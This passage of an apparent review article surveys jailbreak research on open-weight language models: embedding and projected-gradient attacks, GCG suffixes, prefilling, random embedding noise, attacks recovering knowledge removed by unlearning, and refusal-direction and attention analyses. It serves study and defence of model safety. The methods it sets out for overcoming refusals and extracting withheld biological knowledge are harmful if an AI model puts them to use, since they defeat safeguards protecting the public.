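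*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) slightly shifts the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding vectors. Rounding the shifted vectors to the nearest tokens gave back the original request, word for word, on all four models tested. Yet the shifted version often overcame the model's refusals. Each token is the nearest one throughout a region of embedding space, and a model's behaviour can change a good deal within that region. In the toy example, a vector at (0.3, 0.8) rounds to the token at (0, 1), but the vector's loss is 0.10, compared with 0.45 for the token.

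A text-only service can't receive such an input, because the provider's software converts whatever the user types into vectors from the embedding table, and no string produces the vector (0.6, 0.7). An attacker who knew which vectors would overcome a closed model's refusals would still have no way to enter them. Models that accept images are less restricted, because software converts pixel values into vectors for the language model and an attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously. That helps explain why Carlini and colleagues succeeded every time with images on models that had mostly withstood their text attacks.

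### Optimising mixtures of tokens

An attacker can keep the optimiser near real tokens throughout, instead of rounding once at the end. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) does this by adapting a standard attack on image classifiers. At each position in the suffix, every token in the vocabulary gets a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to one. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings.

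In the toy example, a mixture can only reach points inside the triangle whose corners are the three tokens, and (0.6, 0.7) lies outside it. The best mixture is 45% of the token at (1, 0) and 55% of the token at (0, 1), which has a loss of 0.045. The free vector reaches a lower loss, but the mixture's weights show which tokens to try.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
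2. Replace the adjusted weights with the nearest valid set. Weights of 0.7, 0.4 and −0.2, for example, become 0.65, 0.35 and 0. This tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which rules those tokens out for the moment.
3. If the weights are too spread out, concentrate them.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, compute the exact loss for that text, and keep the text if it is the best so far.

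For step 3, Geisler and colleagues measure the spread with the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared weights. It is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even split between two. With a limit of 0.32, the toy mixture of 45% and 55% would have to become 20% and 80%, and its loss would rise from 0.045 to 0.17. The new loss is closer to that of the final text, because rounding to the token at (0, 1) would add 0.28 instead of about 0.41.

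Geisler and colleagues tested PGD on Vicuna 1.3 7B and two versions of Falcon 7B, all released in 2023. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. With 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD performed about 28 steps per second, compared with 0.3 for GCG, partly because it attacked 25 prompts in parallel. The researchers report that PGD was up to ten times faster than GCG at achieving equally strong results.

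Geisler and colleagues tuned PGD and GBDA extensively on Vicuna, which may have helped both. Zou and colleagues measured only 4% for GBDA on a Vicuna model, so tuning may account for much of that difference too. It is also unclear how much the limit on spread helps, because adding it lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, less than the standard error of either figure. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to optimising the weights directly, whereas GBDA draws random blends. PGD could still go many steps without finding a better text, and they conclude that effective text is much harder to find than effective mixtures.

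### Getting a compromised model to write the text

The published version of *Soft Prompt Threats* adds a method that avoids converting the vectors into text. The attacker uses the vectors to stop the model refusing, then asks it to write a jailbreak in ordinary language. Because this jailbreak is text, the attacker can send it to any model.

Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal attack on Llama 2 with half of HarmBench's standard requests. They then had the compromised model write 200 jailbreak prompts for each request in the other half. The success rate was 43.6%, compared with 0% without the attack, when Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks.

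The 43.6% could reflect a few lucky prompts. If a request counted as a success when just one of 200 prompts worked, a success rate of only 0.3% per prompt would give about 45%. The comparison with 0% shows that the vectors got Llama 2 to write jailbreaks, but not that these were better than ones from a model with no refusal training. Still, an embedding attack on a downloaded model can evidently help an attacker who wants text jailbreaks.

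### The safety experiments

Schwinn and colleagues ran individual attacks on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. They also attacked versions of Mistral and Llama 3 that other researchers had trained with circuit breaking, a defence meant to interrupt harmful answers from inside the model. The requests came from HarmBench, and its judge model classified the answers as harmful or not.

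The embedding attack succeeded on every request with all five models, and did so again in a further test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Only one text attack, which used a hand-written template for each model, also reached 100% on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2, but it had no template for the circuit-breaker models. The other three text attacks, including GCG, succeeded on at most 34.5% of requests with Llama 2, at most 23.3% with the circuit-breaker Mistral, and none with the circuit-breaker Llama 3.

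The embedding attack was also much faster. It took an average of 9 steps to get an affirmative response. Schwinn and colleagues report average times of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds per attack, compared with more than 200 seconds for every text attack. Those times probably cover only the steps up to the first success, because the full runs were much longer.

The 100% figure depends on generous scoring. Schwinn and colleagues checked the output at 20 points during each optimisation and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 answers was harmful. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, an attack would pass this test 99% of the time. Answers from the same run aren't independent, but the extra chances clearly help. In an earlier preprint of the paper, prompting the model repeatedly during the optimisation raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%. The measure describes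 the threat fairly, because an attacker who runs the model privately can try 20 times and keep the best answer, but comparing it with results for text attacks is less fair if those attacks had only one chance.

Prefilling may also have contributed to the attack's success. The researchers describe generating text after the request, the free vectors and the target opening. If their software supplied that opening, the model only had to continue a compliant answer, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the success came from the vectors.

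Schwinn and colleagues had to adapt the attack for the circuit-breaker models, allowing ten times as many steps and starting the vectors from a written sentence that urged the model to comply. When they had started from a repeated character, the model often just repeated that character in its answer. They used the first sentence they tried, so the attack didn't require a search for good wording, but its starting point was close to a template jailbreak.

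The universal attacks, trained on half of the HarmBench requests, also worked on the other half, succeeding on 91.6% of them with Llama 2, 97.5% with the defended Mistral and 96.25% with the defended Llama 3. The higher rates for the defended models don't imply that circuit breaking made them weaker, because the runs were longer and the starting point was different.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

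An attacker who has the model's parameters could instead fine-tune it to stop refusing, so Schwinn and colleagues compared a universal attack with fine-tuning on Llama 2. They fine-tuned the model for 50 steps on 100 examples from Anthropic's published set of harmful conversations. The preprint and the published version give different results.

| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests used to optimise the vectors | 130, a quarter of the set | Half of HarmBench's standard requests |
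| Requests used for testing | The other three quarters | The other half |
| Test of success | No stock refusal phrase | HarmBench's judge model |
| Success after fine-tuning | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Steps for the universal attack to match it | 30 | 9 |
| Higher rate reported for the universal attack | 93.6% after 90 steps | 91.6% after 20 steps |

The published figures should take precedence, since a judge that reads the answer is a better test of success than a list of refusal phrases. But fine-tuning scored exactly 88.8% in both the preprint and the published version, which is odd given that the requests and the test of success were different. This could be a coincidence, or the figure could have been carried over from the preprint, in which case the published comparison mixes results from two different tests.

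The number of steps is a poor measure of compute here. If each step of the universal attack covers all the training requests, as its formula implies, then 30 steps over 130 requests process 3,900 requests. Fifty steps of fine-tuning, with ten examples at a time on each graphics card, process 500 examples per card. The embedding attack does need much less memory than fine-tuning, because the optimiser tracks only a few vectors, and it produces a tiny file that works with the original model.

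The experiment shows that an embedding attack can match a short, cheap round of fine-tuning, but not that it would beat a longer one. The gap of about three percentage points between single runs is too small to establish that either method is more effective.

### Low loss and useful answers

An optimiser can make an affirmative opening almost certain without getting a useful answer afterwards. The free vectors may be so specialised for producing "Sure, here is a limerick about kettles" that the model then repeats itself or drifts off topic. Schwinn and colleagues call this overfitting. In the preprint, they found that vectors from the last step of a universal attack did worse than those from earlier steps. Adding more free vectors could also reduce success, as it did for a universal attack on Vicuna, where the rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2%. They saw the same pattern when using embedding attacks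 to recover knowledge that a model had been trained to forget, where vectors that had moved a long way gave worse text and fewer correct answers.

Schwinn and colleagues checked the quality of the answers by measuring perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. On every model, the answers had lower perplexity under attack than without it. This suggests the answers weren't gibberish, but repetitive text also has low perplexity, so the result is weak evidence that they were good.

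They measured toxicity with toxic-bert, a small classifier for abusive language. Scores rose significantly on Llama 2 and Mistral but not on Vicuna, and answers were toxic more often when the attack reached a lower loss. The preprint warns that toxic-bert looks for explicit content and often misses subtler harm. It could therefore score calm instructions for something dangerous lower than an insult with no practical use.

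Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the answers were correct, or test whether forcing an affirmative opening leads to more made-up content. A model forced to start explaining something outside its training data may produce a confident but useless explanation, which the judge could still count as harmful. The success rates therefore measure how often the attack overcomes refusal, and may overstate how often it gives an attacker something that works.

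### Results on newer models

Later tests of the same attack have produced lower success rates. Li and colleagues ran it on Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it harmful. The attack succeeded on 17% to 49% of requests, depending on the model and the benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on 18% of requests from AdvBench, the set that Zou and colleagues published, and 24% from HarmBench, compared with 8% and 7% for GCG. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, GCG did slightly better than the embedding attack on both benchmarks.

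Overfitting is a likely explanation for that last result. Good vectors must exist, because an embedding attack with enough free vectors can use any suffix GCG finds. On AdvBench, 83% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers under the embedding attack contained no refusal phrase, but both judges rated only 18% of answers harmful. The optimiser had apparently stopped most of the refusals without getting the model to provide what was requested. Stricter judging and not having 20 chances per request probably also explain part of the drop from the original 100%.

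Li and colleagues' own attack, which shifts the request's embeddings, did much better, with success rates of 72% to 79% on AdvBench and 38% to 50% on HarmBench. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided changing the request's embeddings because they expected overfitting, but Li and colleagues added a penalty that kept them close to their original values. Part of the improvement came from extra attempts, since the attack could try each request up to four times with different target openings. After the first attempt on AdvBench, its success rate, measured by the refusal-phrase check, was lower than the older attack's on three models and about the same on Qwen3-4B.

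In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 requests. Two, Phi-4-mini and SmolLM3-3B, date from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it labelled unsafe. The attack counted as successful on a request if any of 20 runs produced an unsafe answer.

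| Model | No attack | GCG variant | Schwinn and colleagues' attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 44% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 65% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 77% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 70% | 100% |

The 100% for SmolLM3-3B is little evidence that the attack works, since the model answered nearly everything without it. Mistral-7B also answered nearly everything without an attack, and the embedding attack made it less likely to give a harmful answer, as we would expect from overfitting. Phi-4-mini is the most informative of the newer models, and the attack raised its rate from 16% to 75%.

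The surprising results are in the last column, for which Dubey and colleagues computed no gradients. They added random noise to the request's embeddings, ran the model, and tried again with fresh noise if it refused. The unattacked models also had 20 runs per request, so the effect doesn't come just from asking repeatedly. But the comparison favours the noise in one respect, because the researchers kept trying until it worked. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, some requests took more than 20 tries, and one took 160. After 20 tries, the noise had succeeded on 93% of requests with that model, slightly fewer than the gradient-based attack. Some of the requests that succeeded only with noise were fairly mild, such as those for personalised medical or investment advice.

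Even so, the result suggests that an attacker on these models doesn't need to know which direction lowers the loss, only to be able to feed in vectors that don't match any token. One explanation is that refusal training covers real text, so refusals become unreliable for inputs slightly away from it, even though the model can still understand the request. A text-only service would still block the attack, because the user can't add noise to the embeddings. But a provider that let customers submit their own vectors would be exposed even if it kept the parameters and gradients secret.

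These tests leave out the largest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. Neither team attacked a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Schwinn and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but it dates from 2024.

Embedding attacks can also help developers, since they take little enough compute to run repeatedly while training a model to resist them or comparing it with others. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether quick tests can predict how well a model will withstand a large collection of attacks that takes far more compute to run. Embedding attacks and plain requests both predicted this well, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and used about a thousandth of the compute. A good overall ranking can still miss differences between particular models. In Li and colleagues' results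 on AdvBench, Schwinn and colleagues' attack succeeded 18% of the time on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, while GCG succeeded nearly three times as often on Llama-3.2-3B as on Qwen3-4B.

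## Can embedding attacks recover knowledge a model was trained to forget?

An attack that overcomes refusal works because the model could already produce the answer. For stronger protection of dangerous, private or copyrighted material, some developers use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. If unlearning succeeds, an attacker who overcomes the refusal still gets no useful answer.

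Suppose a model is trained on text stating that Mara Quill, an invented novelist, was born in Leeds. If a user asks where she was born, a model trained to refuse such questions will decline to answer. A model trained to forget her might answer "York", and so might a model that was never trained on text about her. The last two models look the same to the user, but the one trained to forget may still store the link between Quill and Leeds without using it.

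*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the gold standard for unlearning as a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the material to be forgotten. Retraining a large model is expensive, so most methods adjust the existing parameters instead. Many evaluations only check that the model no longer gives the right answers.

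An optimised input is a harder test because it doesn't change the parameters. If it makes the model output "Leeds", the answer came from the parameters, the input or chance. An experiment that rules out the input and chance shows that the model still stores the fact. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the fact is gone, as the early text attacks on Vicuna showed.

### Harry Potter and invented authors

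Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to write 55 questions with short answers, and counted a response as correct if it contained the right keyword. GPT-4 also wrote the affirmative openings that the attack used as targets, and the researchers checked by hand that the openings didn't give away the answers.

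The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly (19 of 55), and the unlearned model answered 3.6% (two). The best embedding attack, which was universal, raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9% (17). When the researchers optimised vectors on a quarter of the questions and tested them on the rest, the model still scored 28.6%.

The 30.9% includes answers that the model never gave as output. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if the keyword appeared either in the normal output or in tokens decoded from the activations after an intermediate layer. The preprint reports the two separately, and the normal output alone reached 25.5%.

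Their second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional writers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these invented facts, then tried to make it forget 1% of them. One unlearning method raised the loss on the facts to be forgotten, and another also kept the loss low on the rest. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with embedding attacks.

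Word overlap is a loose measure of knowledge. "Mara Quill was born in York" shares five of its six words with the correct answer, for a score of 0.83, but the one wrong word is the only important one. This test used "Sure, the answer is" as the target opening, which may have raised the overlap just by making the model reply in the expected form.

### Many attempts against one

The Harry Potter result also depends on how many attempts each model had. Schwinn and colleagues used what they call the cumulative success rate:

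cumulative success rate = questions answered correctly in at least one attempt ÷ all questions

As in their safety experiments, the researchers checked the attacked model's answer 20 times per question, while the original model's 34.5% came from a single attempt. An independent 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would give a score of 33% with 20 attempts and 87% with 100. The attacked model's 30.9% therefore doesn't show that the attack restored nearly all of the original model's knowledge.

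Schwinn and colleagues also tried repeated sampling without an attack, drawing 100 answers to each question from the unlearned model with the randomness tuned for the purpose. This scored 27.8%, slightly better than the embedding attack's 25.5% from normal output, but it used five times as many attempts. Sampling and the attack together reached 38.2%, more than the original model's score, though that comparison would be fair only if the original model also had repeated attempts.

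The researchers argue that a model shouldn't reveal sensitive information even once, however often someone asks. That standard is reasonable for a secret that does damage as soon as it appears. But if a model names 20 different towns as Quill's birthplace, someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which is right. The cumulative rate counts the attack as a success if any of the towns is correct, so it can overstate what an attacker learns.

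### Stored knowledge or a better guess?

The optimised vectors can themselves carry information. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed how much in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, where they optimised vectors towards the exact text they wanted the model to produce. They tried to elicit TOFU answers from models that had never seen the benchmark's invented authors, models fine-tuned on them, and fine-tuned models that had then undergone one of seven unlearning methods.

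With Llama 2, the attack needed an average of 3.07 vectors for the model that had never seen the facts, 2.95 for the fine-tuned model and 3.06 to 3.40 for the unlearned ones. The differences weren't statistically significant. A single vector could make a model output 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. If an attacker optimises towards "Mara Quill was born in Leeds", the output is therefore not evidence of what the model had stored, since the same method could presumably produce "Oslo" instead of "Leeds".

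This objection is serious for tests that put the answer in the target, but it applies much less to Schwinn and colleagues' experiments, because their targets left the answer out. Chen and colleagues also found that the Harry Potter model, when used in a chat format, revealed all the supposedly forgotten information in response to questions they had paraphrased by hand. The model evidently still stored a good deal of that information, which could be extracted without gradients.

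An attack might help a model guess the answer even when the target doesn't contain it. It could make the model name a character instead of changing the subject, and 20 guesses at a likely name will sometimes include the right one. Schwinn and colleagues' experiment on extracting training data has a similar problem. They optimised vectors on 527 sentence pairs from the first Harry Potter book so that Llama-3-8B would continue the first sentence with the second. On 100 other pairs, the average word overlap with the real second sentence rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The model may have been reproducing memorised text, but the vectors could also have steered it towards the book's names and style.

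The missing control is to run the same attack, with the same number of attempts, on a model that never learned the facts. If the attack got 31% on the unlearned model and 10% on this control, guessing could explain about 10 points, and the other 21 would be evidence of stored knowledge. Attacking the original model as well would show how much there was to recover. For Harry Potter, the control would require training a new model on text that leaves him out. TOFU's facts are invented, so Llama 2 before fine-tuning can easily serve as the control.

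### Later tests of unlearning

Łucki and colleagues reduced the problem by using inputs and training examples that contained few or none of the answers. They tested on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, they compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with refusal training on the same topics. RMU disrupts the model's activations when the input concerns a forbidden topic, while NPO trains the model not to produce the answers it should forget. The original model scored 64.4%, and random guessing would score 25%.

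| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing selected directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples without the forgotten material | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The researchers optimised the universal prefix on only six questions, so it couldn't contain the answers to the rest. Ten examples of general biology couldn't teach the model hundreds of specialised facts either. Łucki and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does. They also mention that Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered others that weren't directly related.

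The evidence is strongest for RMU, where two of the attacks restored the model almost to its original score. For NPO, some of the recovery could come from better guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the same as the NPO model under the prefix attack. A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful assistant. Some prefixes got the RMU model responding normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

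Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. Their 11 attacks included the one from Schwinn and colleagues, and they made every attack universal so that the optimiser couldn't force a particular answer. Unlearning cut the WMDP-Bio score from 70% to between 24% and 32%. The best text attack on each model raised it only to between 27% and 39%, while attacks that changed activations or parameters raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods.

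Fine-tuning was especially effective, undoing most of the unlearning within 16 steps and with at most 128 examples. Against six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of this fine-tuning used papers on the forgotten topics, so the model could have learned something new, but one step is very little training to explain such a large gain.

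The exception was a method called TAR, whose best score under attack was 36%. This resistance is of little use to a developer who wants a working model, because the TAR model often had trouble writing fluently and scored 0.12 on a test of longer answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

Across 65 unlearned models, the embedding attack's gains correlated with those of the best text attack, which fits Beyer and colleagues' finding about quick tests. Fine-tuning is a better test of what someone who has the model's parameters could recover.

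The text attacks may have done poorly because Che and colleagues used standard versions. The best of these reached 34% on RMU, compared with 53.9% for the prefix that Łucki and colleagues designed for unlearned models. RMU's disruption starts when the model processes the forbidden topic, so Łucki and colleagues put the optimised tokens before the question, where they could prevent the disruption. The two teams used different base models, so the attack design may not explain the whole gap.

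### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the pretraining text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

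To make guessing harder, they removed WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer when the alternatives were not shown. The filtered models scored at about chance on that test.

The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what defences added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, as we would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the defence that interrupts harmful answers from inside the model.

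The filtered models can also serve as a rough version of the missing control. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them with universal changes to their activations, optimised on 32 separate questions. Scores rose on the multiple-choice test but not on the one without visible alternatives. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If so, some of the recovery that Łucki, Che and their colleagues measured may have the same cause. Training on deliberately false biology also often raised the filtered models' scores, when it should have lowered them.

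O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were also less capable than other open-weight models of similar size, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

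Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review evidence that filtering training data can remove knowledge of a broad scientific field but works less well for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as toxicity and complying with harmful requests. A model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory technique, but it can learn to be rude from almost any large collection of text. One attempt to filter the data for OpenAI's GPT-OSS was ineffective. It is also unclear how filtering could separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

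A model whose training data was filtered to exclude a fact can still use that fact if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each accompanied by a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the passages. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. An attacker would still have to find the right passage, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for it directly may gain little from the model.

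## Why do optimised inputs stop a model from refusing?

Most open-weight models still store the knowledge they are trained to withhold, and an attacker can extract it with GCG or an embedding attack without knowing why these attacks work. Some researchers argue that they work because refusal training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Others trace refusal to a small number of directions in the model's activations, which an input can suppress. There is also evidence that suffix tokens weaken the request's influence at the point where the answer begins.

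### Refusal training that stops after a few tokens

Training can make an answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its opening. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting a limerick when asked, and a 95% chance of finishing one it has started, so it produces a limerick about 86% of the time. If refusal training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, the model produces a limerick only about 0.1% of the time. It now seems unwilling to write limericks, but anyone who can get it to start one will still get the whole poem 95% of the time.

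Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real refusal training takes much the same shortcut. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had no refusal training. The Llama base model answered 68.6% of harmful requests when it could begin freely, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so a model can appear safe after learning only to begin its answers with a refusal.

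The researchers then took harmful answers and measured, token by token, how much the chat model's probabilities differed from the base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They attributed this to how the chat model was trained. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse. In the later rounds of training, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful text that would be penalised.

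Prefilling exploits this directly by supplying the start of the model's answer. The Llama chat model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when it was given the first five tokens of one, and 57.0% of the time when it was given the first 40.

Qi and colleagues tested whether shallow training was the cause by making the training deeper. They fine-tuned the chat model on examples in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through, then attacked it again.

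| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

After the extra training, prefilling almost stopped working, while GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. If a suffix only produced an affirmative opening, it should do no better than supplying an opening directly, yet it did several times better. The comparison is imperfect because the prefilled text came from harmful answers rather than affirmative openings. It is also unclear how much of GCG's decline came from teaching the model to refuse partway through an answer. Half of the time, the new safety examples trained it to refuse from the first token, which may have strengthened its ordinary refusals.

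Later work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers train the model. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of a common training method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard version. The gap persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer, and the models trained with the staged version resisted prefilling better.

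A model that has begun a harmful answer still has the information it would need to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn were inserted again partway through its answer. The activations at those tokens differed between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference became clearer the further the answer had gone. This suggests that a shallowly trained model can still detect the harm but has learned to act on it only at the beginning of an answer.

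### Refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in a chat model's activations by averaging them over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then taking the difference between the two averages. The resulting vector is now usually called the refusal direction. The activations on a given request can point along it strongly, weakly or not at all.

A difference in averages is only a correlation, so the vector might reflect the subject of the requests rather than the decision to refuse. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* summarises two interventions that provide causal evidence. Erasing the vector's direction from the activations largely stopped the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, such as a request for the benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with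 72 billion parameters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method on the newer Qwen3-8B, with both interventions as checks.

Arditi and colleagues also examined adversarial suffixes, which can affect the activations only through the input, and found that they stop the refusal direction from building up across the layers. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that prompts optimised against Llama 3 8B aligned with the refusal direction in a pattern across layers that neither harmless nor ordinary harmful prompts showed, so optimisation doesn't simply make a harmful request look harmless to the model.

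### More than one direction

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report that erasing the original direction in Gemma 2 2B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8, so the direction evidently carries something besides refusal. They used gradients to search for a direction that would change refusals without affecting harmless answers. Erasing the one they found lowered the score only to 51.4.

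The researchers used the same search to find many other directions that worked. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had groups of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal, as did combinations of those directions with positive weights. The larger groups were less reliable, especially in small models.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers, because each layer mixes its inputs. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still affected refusal, though each additional one had less effect. On Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together overcame refusal more often than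 erasing the original direction.

They also tested whether a prompt could affect one of these independent directions. They used GCG to optimise suffixes both to weaken that direction and to produce the usual affirmative opening. The resulting suffixes weakened the direction, and they overcame refusal 36% of the time, about as often as erasing it directly. Text can evidently affect more than the original direction. But the 36% doesn't show how much the weakened direction contributed, because the suffixes were also optimised for an affirmative opening.

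In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, lacks necessary details, or requires something the model can't do, such as tasting soup. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

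Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. This weakens one of the two causal arguments for a single direction. If adding any of many different vectors makes a model refuse, finding one that does is weak evidence that the model normally uses it.

Erasing directions was more informative. Without the safety direction, refusals of dangerous requests collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The single direction therefore remains a good approximation for jailbreakers, who care only about dangerous requests. Joad and colleagues caution that their interventions test whether the directions are relevant to refusal and don't establish that they cause it.

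Models may also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction's tokens and another for refusal at the tokens that follow. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction and leave the harmfulness direction intact. For suffixes, this follows partly from token order, because a suffix comes after the request and can't change the activations at the request's tokens.

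### Attention at the start of the answer

If a suffix can't change how the model represents the request, it has to act at a later position. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last template token, one of the fixed markers that chat software adds after the user's text. At that position, attention (the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier positions) combines contributions from the request, the suffix and the rest of the prompt.

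Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this step in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised on a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

The first experiment took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. This is largely to be expected, because the suffix can influence the first word of the answer only through those tokens. Without that influence, the model starts its answer almost as if the suffix weren't there.

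In a second version of the test, the researchers supplied an affirmative opening, so the suffix no longer had to produce one, and blocked the same route. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. Prefilling was also more effective with GCG suffixes than with filler text. Like GCG's remaining success after deeper refusal training, these results suggest that a suffix does more than produce the opening words.

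In the reverse experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues paired failed and successful attacks on the same request. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This shows where the jailbreak takes effect, but it is weaker evidence that the suffix is responsible, because the copied values also include the request's contribution.

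To measure the suffix's share, they defined a dominance score:

dominance of the suffix = (suffix's contribution · total) ÷ (total · total)

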